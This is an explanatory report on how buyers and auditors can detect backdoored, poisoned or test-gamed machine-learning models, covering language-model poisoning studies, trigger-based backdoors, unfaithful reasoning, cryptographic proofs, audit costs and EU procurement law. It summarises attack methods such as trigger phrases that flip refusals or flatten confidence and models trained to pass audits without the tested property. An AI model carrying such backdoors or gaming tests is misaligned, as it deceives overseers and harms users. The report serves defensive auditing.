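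A user can sometimes get correct answers from a faulty program without knowing which questions it gets wrong. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n, so that results wrap around like the hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks for x + u and y − u, and then asks the program to add the two answers. The chance that at least one of the three steps goes wrong is at most about 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets x + y itself wrong.

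For a machine-learning model, the method also queries random inputs that each look like ordinary cases and combines the answers. It doesn't need the model's weights, but the correct labels must follow a suitable mathematical form. The proofs cover labels close to a linear or polynomial function, and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Mammogram labels are unlikely to be that simple.

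Randomized smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of an input, is easier to apply to images. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that it can neutralise backdoors that rely on changes much smaller than the noise, but a supplier that knows the noise level can plan for larger changes. In the 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues add that a supplier can corrupt the labels of all inputs close to one person's data, so that the model gives the same wrong answer for the noisy copies.

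There is more practical evidence about repairing models after an outsider has poisoned the data. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) retrained models on trusted data equal to 1% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet, while pushing the models' internal representations away from the original ones. This repaired every backdoor they tested and reduced accuracy by at most 2%. They also found that using more poisoned examples makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. Attackers who control the weights can make backdoors harder both to remove and to detect.

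Reese and colleagues are more cautious about repair in general, since it always reduces accuracy somewhat and isn't guaranteed to remove the backdoor. Lukas and Kerschbaum judged their repairs by whether triggers still changed labels, so a buyer would have to test the repaired model's robustness, calibration and explanations again.

### When the supplier trains for the test

A supplier that knows the tests can train a model to pass them, much as Noppel trained a network to fool three explanation methods at once. If the buyer tests for small changes to an image and the supplier makes its model withstand all of them, the buyer gets a better model. But training to the tests is a problem when a model can pass without having the property the buyer wants. For example, a lender's software can pass a test for stable explanations by always giving the same false one.

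Even without special training, a supplier can make many models and submit them until one passes. If an inadequate model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, ten submissions give a 65% chance that at least one will pass. Le and Cao warn that a lucky random seed may not keep its advantage on new data. The buyer should therefore limit resubmissions and use a second set of images to retest any model that passes.

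The TrojAI organisers had to prevent the groups developing detectors from learning the tests. They ran each group's software on secret test models, on machines without a network connection, and limited how often a group could submit. A buyer can similarly run the delivered model offline on its own set of reference images, withhold the detailed results from the supplier and replace the images after each attempt.

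The contract can state which properties the buyer will test and the levels required, without naming the images, perturbation sizes or explanation methods. If the auditor chooses three explanation methods at random from ten, and the supplier has prepared for six of the ten, the chance that it has prepared for all three is 1 in 6. A supplier might object that a secret test lets the buyer invent a reason to reject the model. The auditor can prevent this by leaving a sealed test plan with a third party before delivery and opening it afterwards.

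### Checking where the model came from

Secret tests still can't find a trigger that none of their inputs contain, so checking how the supplier made the model also helps. The supplier can record its data sources, training code, settings and random seeds, and save copies of the model during training. It can also give the auditor cryptographic fingerprints of the data files before training starts, so the auditor can detect any later change to them. The auditor can compare a random sample of the files with their original sources, then repeat part of the training from one saved copy and see whether the result is close to the next saved copy.

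A dishonest supplier could still tamper during a part of training that nobody repeats. Even checking the whole run isn't enough if the supplier chose the random numbers, because the attack in the second theorem on undetectable backdoors requires control of only those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together. A cryptographic proof of correct training would avoid repeating the work, but according to Rabanser and colleagues, such proofs are feasible only for simple models.

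Auditors can test some claims about a model's origin without any records. To check whether one language model derives from another, Nikolić and colleagues give both the same random prompts and count how often they produce the same next word or word fragment. The suspected copy probably derives from the other model if the two agree significantly more often than the copy agrees with unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the matches they reported were correct, and they found 80–90% of the true matches. The test could reveal that a product builds on a model with a known backdoor, although the researchers assume the supplier has not tried to disguise the connection.

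The most thorough check is for the buyer to repeat the whole training run on vetted data with its own random seed. A buyer that can afford this doesn't need to determine whether the delivered model contains a trigger, because it can use the retrained model instead.

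## Applying the checks to language models

Hardly any buyer can afford to retrain a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Such a model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Its developer first trains it on a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Further training, called post-training, then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions.

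Buyers commonly compare language models by benchmark score, the share of questions in a standard test that a model answers correctly. This score is a form of clean accuracy and can miss the same problems. The other checks are harder to apply to language models.

| Check on a classifier | Counterpart for a language model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Benchmark score | Says little about topics outside the test |
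| Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on reworded questions and on inputs with hostile text | Sentences have no agreed measure of distance |
| Certified radius | None in common use | |
| Calibration error | The same error, computed from token probabilities or from confidence stated in words | Ordinary post-training distorts both |
| Attributions | Written reasoning | Convincing reasoning may not be what produced the answer |

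### Poisoned models with normal benchmark scores

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on medical language models by adding AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a popular collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, the hospital group whose researchers ran the study, the risk of medical harm rose significantly even when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. The most popular open-source benchmarks for medical models did not detect the poisoning.

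The team also developed a check that flagged 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. It compares the statements in a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. The team designed it to screen answers while a model is in use, but a buyer could also use it in an acceptance test. The buyer would ask the delivered model and several rivals the same open questions and count how many of each model's statements contradict the graph, but would first need to know how often the check flags sound answers. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* also recommends comparing answers with biomedical knowledge bases and argues that benchmark performance can't be the main evidence of safety.

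The medical study supports the case against accuracy-only audits by analogy, because its poison changed the content of the model's answers rather than its robustness, calibration or explanations. A benchmark with enough questions on the poisoned topics could in principle have exposed the false claims, but adding questions would not expose a change in confidence or reasoning.

Other attacks on content also leave benchmark scores nearly unchanged. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) 12 models on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poison made a model include a chosen name, place, animal or year in one kind of writing, such as poems, without any trigger. Under the most effective settings for each model, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12, but its average success rate over all settings was 38.8%. Scores on three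 standard benchmarks changed by an average of one point.

Training on a poisoned dataset can even improve a model's benchmark scores. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered only the worked reasoning in training examples and kept the questions and correct final answers. Altered chemistry examples, for instance, could bias a model's product recommendations when someone asked about online privacy. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time, while scores on three reasoning benchmarks rose by 10–15%. The scores probably rose because the model was trained on worked solutions, which would help with or without the poison. Still, a developer who judged the dataset by these scores would have a reason to use it.

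### How few poisoned documents are enough

Measuring poison as a percentage of the training data can make poisoning look harder than it is. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

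The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data, about a sixth of the poisoned share in the medical study.

The result may not carry over to misinformation or miscalibration. Ordinary documents don't contain the backdoor's trigger, so nothing in the clean data contradicts what the model learns about it. But many accurate documents contradict false claims about a common drug, and a model's general calibration depends on all of its training. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive realistic post-training, and in other experiments further training on clean data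 weakened them.

They also poisoned the safety fine-tuning of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that it would refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, refused every harmful request without the trigger and complied with 96% of those with it. The table compares this model with the original and with one fine-tuned on unpoisoned data, using 100 questions per test.

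| Test | Original | Fine-tuned, no poison | Fine-tuned, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA, correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest, harmless questions refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

Fine-tuning clearly lowered the scores, partly because the models had trouble answering with just a letter. But the poisoned model scored higher than the unpoisoned one on all three benchmarks, so a buyer choosing by these scores would take the poisoned one. It also refused more harmless questions, but with only 100 questions the difference could be due to chance. A test of harmful requests would also have missed the poisoning unless the auditor happened to include the trigger or a similar phrase. Similar phrases set off the harmful behaviour about 7% of the time.

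### Rewording and hostile text

To test a language model's robustness, an auditor can reword benchmark questions and check whether the model's answers stay correct. For images, the auditor can limit each change to 1/255 per pixel, but text has no comparable unit. Counting changed words doesn't work, because adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Someone therefore has to confirm that each reworded question still has the same correct answer.

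The average score over the versions can hide inconsistency. Suppose a model scores 90% on each of five versions of a test. If it always fails on the same questions, the share of questions it answers correctly in every version is 90%. If its errors fall at random, that share is only about 59%. The auditor should report this share as well as the average, and compare both with the results of similar models.

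A certified radius is hard to apply to text. Randomized smoothing adds small random numbers to an image's pixels, which can't be done to words. Researchers can certify some text classifiers against a fixed list of synonym swaps, but such a list leaves out most rewordings and still produces many versions to cover. If ten words in a question have five synonyms each, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions. A chatbot's free-form answers are even harder to certify, because the guarantee is that a label stays the same, and these answers have no definite label.

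Models that read web pages or documents also have to withstand hostile text planted there. *Too Fast to Doubt?* tested four models on 1,440 simple browser tasks, each with an ordinary page and two versions containing a false comment. On average, the models chose correctly on 91.0% of the ordinary pages. But on 81.2% of the tasks, at least one of the two comments led to the answer the attacker wanted.

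The attacker in this experiment poisoned the pages, not the training data, so failing such a test is not evidence that someone tampered with a model's training. When ordinary models fail this often, a poisoned model is also hard to tell apart from them because its score can't fall much lower.

### Confidence in probabilities and in words

On multiple-choice questions, an auditor can read the probability that the model gives to each answer letter and compute ECE as for a classifier. Open questions are harder, because the model may split its probability between the same answer worded differently, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The auditor can ask the question 20 times and group the answers by meaning. If 18 of them mean "Paris", the confidence is 90%.

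The auditor can also ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage. This works even when the supplier provides only text, without probabilities. But *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) treats stated confidence and confidence based on probabilities as separate measures, and either can be wrong. It also cites evidence that post-training can change stated confidence even when the model gets better at its tasks. An auditor should therefore measure the kind of confidence that users will see.

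Overconfidence is common in unpoisoned models. Zhao, He and colleagues write in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) that language models tend to state high confidence even when their answers are wrong. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), training on instructions and human feedback pushes stated confidence further towards certainty. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, would make even a perfectly calibrated model overconfident.

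A high expected calibration error (ECE) is weak evidence of tampering unless it is clearly higher than the ECE of models with similar post-training. Tampering is also harder to notice if untampered models already output 95% confidence for nearly every answer, because stated confidence then has little room to rise.

The false comments in *Too Fast to Doubt?* also damaged calibration. Average ECE rose from 2.6% on ordinary pages to 36.7% with one kind of false comment and 36.1% with the other. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) found a similar problem with stated confidence. A model answered questions using a document collection and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Of the answers rated 5, 91.4% were correct with the clean collection and 61.6% with a poisoned one.

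Again, neither experiment involved poisoned training. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found high calibration errors for stated confidence even before attacks on the input, as well as after them. An acceptance test should therefore measure calibration on hostile inputs separately.

### A trigger that makes a model unsure

In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) tampered with models' confidence directly. They fine-tuned four models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions with six options each. The training preserved each model's usual answers to questions without a trigger. When a question contained a trigger, it pushed the probabilities of the six options towards equal, while aiming to keep the original answer slightly ahead. The attacker must control the training procedure, so this is an attack by a supplier or someone who fine-tunes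 models for others.

The researchers tried three triggers: a short inserted text, a change from "Answer:" to "The answer is", and instructions rewritten in Shakespearean style. The table shows each poisoned model's accuracy without and with the trigger.

| Model | Inserted text | "The answer is" | Shakespearean style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.6% → 64.2% | 61.0% → 59.8% | 62.4% → 64.0% |
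| Qwen2 7B | 60.0% → 53.2% | 60.2% → 61.0% | 59.2% → 61.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 63.4% | 72.8% → 71.0% | 70.6% → 70.4% |
| Yi 34B | 73.8% → 76.8% | 75.2% → 75.8% | 74.4% → 72.4% |

The reported success rate was 100% for the first three models and at least 93.6% for Yi. The inserted text also changed some answers, lowering Mistral's accuracy by 11 points and Qwen2's by 7. The other two triggers changed accuracy by at most 2 points.

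The success rate includes any rise in uncertainty, however small. If a trigger only shifted the probabilities at random, uncertainty would still rise on about half of the questions, so Mistral's 57.2% on medical questions is close to no effect. The 100% rates show a consistent effect, but not its size, and Zeng and colleagues report no ECE.

An ordinary benchmark would miss this attack, and so would a calibration test without the trigger. Rewording the prompts could reveal it if the auditor also recorded the probabilities. An auditor might well try "The answer is", a natural variation, but is much less likely to try Shakespearean English. Using "The answer is" would barely change accuracy but would lower confidence across the whole test. If the six probabilities became nearly equal, confidence would fall to about 17% while Mistral still answered 71% of the questions correctly. About a dozen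 questions would reveal a gap that large.

Defenses did not reliably stop the attack. Further training on another 2,000 clean questions left its success rate on Mistral at 100%. Removing suspicious words from the input reduced the rate to 98%, and deleting the 20% of the model's weights closest to zero reduced it to 76.8%. Zeng and colleagues did not test the model's stated confidence, which might stay high while the probabilities flatten. A mismatch between the two could give an auditor another clue, although it also occurs in unpoisoned models.

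### Testing written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users often read it as an explanation. Unlike an attribution, this reasoning is text the model generates, so poisoned training can change it directly. Reasoning is faithful if it describes what led to the answer.

An auditor can test whether a model's stated reasoning includes what influenced its answer by adding a misleading hint. Suppose a model answers C to a medical question, then changes its answer to B when the auditor adds a note that a professor prefers B. If its reasoning discusses only the patient's symptoms, it has left out the note's effect on the answer. The auditor should also repeat the original question several times, because some answers change from run to run without any hint. The test score is the share of hint-driven changes in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

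This test covers only the influences that the auditor thinks to add. Reading the model's reasoning is not a good substitute. *DecepChain* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that both people and language models struggle to tell deliberately planted false reasoning from ordinary reasoning.

Explanations can still help to expose a trigger when it appears in use. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, ask a text classifier for a label and a short explanation, then check how much of the explanation comes from the input:

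D = 1 − max(G₁, G₂)

G₁ is the share of the explanation's meaningful words that occur in the input, and G₂ is the explanation's similarity to the closest clause in the input. Suppose a trigger makes a model label the review "dull and far too long" as positive, with the explanation "praises the acting". Neither "praises" nor "acting" occurs in the review, so D is 1. The method sends an input to a reviewer if D is higher than for about 95% of clean examples with the same predicted label. It requires 256 clean examples but needs no access to the model's weights or probabilities.

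Liu and Zou tested two models, five datasets and four kinds of backdoor. In 39 of the 40 combinations, the check missed fewer than 10% of the attacks and flagged at most 3.7% of clean inputs. In the remaining combination, it missed about half of the attacks.

The check became much weaker when the attacker also trained the model to give explanations that matched the input. On news articles, with the threshold set to flag 10% of clean inputs, 69% to 92% of attacks got through. Liu and Zou then added a version of the deletion test. They asked the model to quote its evidence, then checked whether it gave the same label from the quotes alone and from the article without them. With this test added, 46% to 63% of attacks got through.

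The method examines one input at a time, so it can't establish before delivery that a model is free of poisoning. But if the buyer keeps running the method after the model goes into use, it can catch a trigger that no acceptance test contained.

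## What each check costs and in what order to run them

Few buyers can afford every check on every model. For an image classifier, measuring calibration along with accuracy takes almost no extra computing, but certifying robustness can take thousands of times as much computing as measuring accuracy. Labelled images and skilled staff often cost more than the computing.

### A budget in model evaluations

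One model evaluation is one run of the model on one image. Computing a gradient adds a backward pass, which takes about as long as two evaluations. Each step of a PGD attack computes a gradient, so it counts as three evaluations.

To work out what the evaluations cost, the auditor needs the rental price of a graphics processor. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, lists the modest L40S at $0.97 an hour in October 2026. The more powerful H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, but its median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), so comparing offers can save money. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the newer B200's implied price at $9.52 an hour in late November, so it saves money only if it runs the model more than about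 3.5 times as fast as an H100 rented for $2.74.

The illustrative budget below assumes that a small model processes 2,000 images a second on an L40S and a large one processes 20 a second on an H100 at $2.74.

| Check | Evaluations | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 10,000 images | 10,000 | 5 seconds, under $0.01 | 8 minutes, $0.38 |
| Calibration on the same outputs | Almost none | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
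| The same images with five kinds of noise | 50,000 | 25 seconds, under $0.01 | 42 minutes, $1.90 |
| PGD on 1,000 images, 50 steps at each of five sizes | 750,000 | 6 minutes, $0.10 | 10 hours, $29 |
| Explaining 200 images ten times, 1,000 evaluations each | 2,000,000 | 17 minutes, $0.27 | 28 hours, $76 |
| Certifying 500 images, 100,000 noisy copies each | 50,000,000 | 7 hours, $6.74 | 694 hours, $1,903 |

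Certification accounts for 95% of the total computation. Using 10,000 noisy copies per image would cut its computation by 90%, but at σ = 0.25 the largest radius it could certify would fall from 0.95 to 0.80. The noise test can also use fewer images, since 100 would be enough to reveal a gap as large as the one He and colleagues found for VGG16 under Gaussian noise.

Comparing classes or models adds to the cost. Certifying 500 images in each of ten classes takes 500 million evaluations, or about $19,000 for the large model. The auditor also has to train any reference models. Training one on 200,000 images for 50 passes takes about 30 million evaluations, fewer than certifying 500 images. Training 19 of them and running every check except certification on all 20 models would cost about $84 for the small model and $24,000 for the large one. Certification would raise the large model's total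 to about $62,000.

### Labels, access and staff

Expert labels can cost more than all of that computing. Suppose two radiologists label each mammography examination, and each takes a minute and costs $200 an hour. Labelling 10,000 examinations then costs about $67,000. A hospital can save most of this by using past examinations whose outcomes it already knows.

Small groups are expensive to test by random sampling. Detecting a 10-point calibration gap in a known group takes about 70 members. At the same labelling cost, their labels cost about $470, plus the cost of finding them. If the group makes up 1% of patients and the auditor samples at random, the labels cost about $47,000.

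The buyer may have to pay for labels again with each new version of the model, because old test data can leak. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed that a supplier who knows the audit data in advance can pass with a model that scores over 99% accuracy on that data but below 30% on new samples from the same source.

Restricted access to the model also increases the number of evaluations and can add fees. With gradients, PGD needs 150,000 evaluations to test 1,000 images at one perturbation size. An attack that uses only the model's outputs needs 5 million, at 5,000 queries per image. If the supplier runs the model on its own server and charges a tenth of a cent per image, the accuracy test costs $10, the explanation test $2,000 and certification $50,000.

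Staff time depends on the team's experience. As a rough assumption, an engineer who costs $1,000 a day might need half a day each for the calibration and noise checks, three days each for explanations and certification, and five days for the attack test. The attack test takes longest because the engineer has to try the software on a public model and look for gradient masking. For the small model, the attack test would therefore cost $5,000 in staff time and 10 cents in computing.

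False alarms cost money. Suppose one delays a hospital's project and adds $20,000 of work. With 40 uncorrected comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%, so the expected cost is about $17,000. Keeping that chance at 5% reduces the expected cost to $1,000, but the stricter limits will also miss more real faults.

### Paying for a proof instead of access

A supplier that won't hand over its model can still let an auditor check calibration through a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. In Rabanser and colleagues' method, the supplier first commits to its model by publishing a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them. It then proves that the stated probabilities for each item in the reference set came from those weights. Finally, it proves that the gap between confidence and accuracy in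 every bin is below an agreed limit, and the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

On a laptop, this took 0.42 seconds per loan record and 0.73 seconds per income record, so 1,000 records take 7 to 12 minutes. For an image classifier, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 GB of exchanged data per image. At that rate, 1,000 images take about 92 hours, and testing 70 members of a suspected group takes about six and a half hours. Rabanser and colleagues suggest splitting the work among several machines or using a smaller reference set.

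*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why proofs are so slow. A proof has to account for every intermediate value the network computes, and it uses exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while AI chips are built for fast, low-precision arithmetic.

Newer systems are not always faster. The table compares the laptop estimate with *Bionetta* (2025), *ZKTorch* (2025) and zkPyTorch, a product of the company Polyhedra. The networks, image sizes and machines differ, so the figures are only rough orders of magnitude.

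| Proof system | Network | One image | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues, on a laptop | ResNet-50 | 333 seconds | 92 hours |
| *Bionetta*, with its main shortcut | ResNet18 | 15 seconds | 4 hours |
| *Bionetta*, without the shortcut | ResNet18 | 270 seconds | 75 hours |
| *ZKTorch*, on a server with 4 TB of memory | ResNet-50 | 6,270 seconds | 73 days |
| zkPyTorch, on one processor core | VGG16, CIFAR-10 images | 2.2 seconds | 37 minutes |

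The shortcut in *Bionetta* assumes that the weights are public, so a supplier that wants to hide them can't use it. The proofs in *ZKTorch* are slow to produce but only 85 KB. zkPyTorch can keep a model secret and is fast enough to make a calibration audit practical for small images. Hospital images are much larger, so a buyer would have to ask for a trial run.

Proofs for language models have also become affordable for small audits. Xia and colleagues' survey includes a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. One pass is enough to get the answer probabilities for a multiple-choice question. Testing 1,000 questions of up to that length would take about 223 hours on an A100 processor and cost about $300 at the price Mills lists. The fastest system in the survey, from a vendor, proves 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model.

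Some faster methods weaken the guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) prepares its evidence in milliseconds, where a full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds, but its guarantee depends on more than cryptographic assumptions. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves only a random sample of the model's computations, which still takes 450 seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. With the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Its first version also does not cover token probabilities, so an auditor could not use it to check calibration based on them.

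*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) also advances robustness proofs, with a method for proving that no change below a set size alters a hidden network's label for a given input. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, about a ninth as many as ResNet-50, the supplier needs 5 minutes to make a proof and the auditor needs 10 seconds to check it. Making proofs for 500 images would take the supplier about 42 hours.

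Proofs of training now extend beyond simple models too. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves one step of fine-tuning in 122 to 249 seconds for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, so 1,000 steps take 34 to 69 hours. It covers fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Such a proof shows the supplier followed the declared procedure, but that procedure may have used poisoned data.

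A proof is unnecessary if the buyer can run the delivered model on its own machines. If the supplier refuses, both sides could use trusted hardware, a protected part of a chip that certifies which program it ran. Xia and colleagues describe this as fast, but both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer. Whichever method they use, the supplier should commit to the model before it sees the reference set, because a proof does not stop the supplier from training on that set.

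### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth running if

p × d × L > C + (1 − p) × a × F

Here p is the chance that the model has the fault, d is the chance that the check catches it, and L is the loss avoided by catching it, less the cost of replacing the model. C is the cost of the check, a is the chance that it fails a sound model, and F is the cost of handling that false alarm. p and d should cover only faults that earlier checks would miss.

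Suppose a hospital is buying the large model to decide which mammograms a second radiologist reads. An undetected fault would cost it $2 million and a false alarm $20,000. A small company is buying the small model to sort customers' holiday photographs. An undetected fault would cost it $20,000 and a false alarm $2,000. Each check has a 5% risk of a false alarm, and both buyers already have labelled images. The chances of a fault and of catching it are also assumptions. Each pair of amounts gives the expected loss avoided, then the expected cost.

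| Check | Chance of fault | Chance of catching it | Hospital | Photo company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 5% | 90% | $90,000 / $1,450 | $900 / $600 |
| Noise | 5% | 70% | $70,000 / $1,450 | $700 / $600 |
| Explanations | 2% | 50% | $20,000 / $4,100 | $200 / $3,100 |
| Attack | 2% | 70% | $28,000 / $6,000 | $280 / $5,100 |
| Certification | 2% | 1% | $400 / $5,900 | $4 / $3,100 |

The hospital should run every check except certification. The photo company should stop after calibration and noise, and can skip calibration if its app ignores confidence. Certification has only a 1% chance of catching the fault because ordinarily trained models have certified radii close to zero even when they haven't been poisoned. That chance would be much higher for a model trained on noisy images, like the models Mehra and colleagues poisoned, and the hospital should probably run certification in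 that case.

Buyers rarely know p, but they can work out how large it must be:

p > (C + aF) / (dL + aF)

The attack test is worthwhile for the hospital unless the chance of hidden fragility is below about 0.4% (roughly 1 in 230). The photo company's break-even point is 36%, so it should skip the test even if its guess at that chance is ten times too low.

The value of p should include accidental faults, since an overconfident model harms the buyer whatever the cause. Rabanser and colleagues found calibration errors in models that had not been tampered with, which suggests that accidental faults may be much more common than tampering. L should include harm to patients or applicants. A lender that counts only its own losses could conclude that an unfair delay for some applicants isn't worth looking for.

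The rule treats p as fixed, but a dishonest supplier may exploit any test that the buyer always skips. A company that receives many models could run the attack test on one in ten, chosen at random, which would cost about $500 per delivery on average.

### Deciding which test comes first

If the buyer stops as soon as a model fails, the order of the tests affects the cost. Suppose test A costs c_A and fails a share f_A of models, and test B costs c_B and fails a share f_B. If the failures are independent, the expected cost is c_A + (1 − f_A)c_B with A first and c_B + (1 − f_B)c_A with B first. Running A first is cheaper when

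f_A / c_A > f_B / c_B

In the hospital example, about 9% of models would fail the $500 calibration check and 6% would fail the attack test, which costs about $5,030. Both rates include false alarms. The expected cost of the pair is about $5,060 if the calibration check comes first, compared with $5,500 if the attack test does. The calibration check should also come first because the auditor needs its results to correct the attack test for extreme confidence.

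The same calculation puts explanations slightly ahead of the attack test, but somewhat different staff costs would reverse them.

| Stage | Test | When to skip it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy, overall and by class | Never |
| 1 | Calibration, overall and in important groups | Nobody uses the confidence scores, and no attack test will follow |
| 2 | Noise | Inputs cannot be noisy, as with a form that offers only fixed choices |
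| 3 | Explanations | Nobody sees them or relies on them |
| 4 | Attack | The possible loss is small, or nobody could alter the inputs and the noise results are good |
| 5 | Comparison with reference models | A fixed limit is enough to decide on acceptance, and no score needs explaining |
| 6 | Certification | The supplier promises no certified radius, and no system uses one to make decisions |

The auditor can also run a stage in two parts. PGD on 100 images at one size takes only 15,000 evaluations and would easily reveal a difference as large as the one that He and colleagues found for VGG16 under attack. The auditor needs the full 750,000 evaluations only if the result is close to the limit.

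The buyer should repeat the first two stages after every update, even if accuracy has not changed. For the large model, they require about $2 of computing, a day of an engineer's time and any new labels. The later stages need repeating if those results shift or the supplier changes the model's design or training data.

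## What procurement rules and contracts ask buyers to test

A buyer can run these checks only if the law or the contract gives it access to the model, suitable data and a right to refuse delivery. By late 2026, official rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain often mentioned robustness or poisoning but hardly ever calibration. None of the documents below sets a pass mark for robustness, calibration or explanations.

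### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who is creditworthy, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, suppliers must also declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Another article requires the instructions to include the level of robustness the supplier has tested for, but neither article prescribes a metric.

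One paragraph of Article 15 covers robustness to errors and faults, such as a noisy scanner. A separate paragraph covers attacks and names data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. A supplier's "robustness report" may cover only errors and faults, so a buyer should ask whether it includes an attack test.

The paragraph on attacks applies to "unauthorised third parties", which covers an outsider who poisons the data but not a supplier that tampers with its own model. The duty to be accurate would not help much in the supplier's case either, because the lender's model described by Rabanser and colleagues kept its accuracy. Discrimination law might help against such a supplier.

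Calibration does not appear in Article 15, but the Commission has to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", which could include calibration. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) find legal shortcomings in the provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

These duties do not bind anyone yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

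Technical standards were supposed to supply the missing detail. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published one such standard. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies it as EN 18286:2026. It covers quality management, or how a supplier organises its work, so buyers can't take a robustness limit from it.

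For now, suppliers may be able to prove compliance with little more than paperwork. The checklist in *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the supplier has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A supplier could answer yes even if those reports showed very poor results.

### The EU's model contract

Public buyers can set their own terms by contract before 2027. They can attach the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which is a working document. Under these clauses, the supplier tests the system before delivery "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. The buyer can audit the supplier once a year and after any "Substantial Modification", and can set a deadline for repairs. The annex on robustness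 lists data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples.

The accuracy annex contains only an instruction to describe the required levels, and no annex covers calibration. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls the article on accuracy and robustness "an empty shell". The clauses also omit acceptance terms, which the buyer has to put in the main contract. A lighter version for non-high-risk AI, which the OECD summarises in *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026), also covers robustness. According to Sanchez-Graells, the 2023 edition of this lighter version left out the default terms on audits and corrective action.

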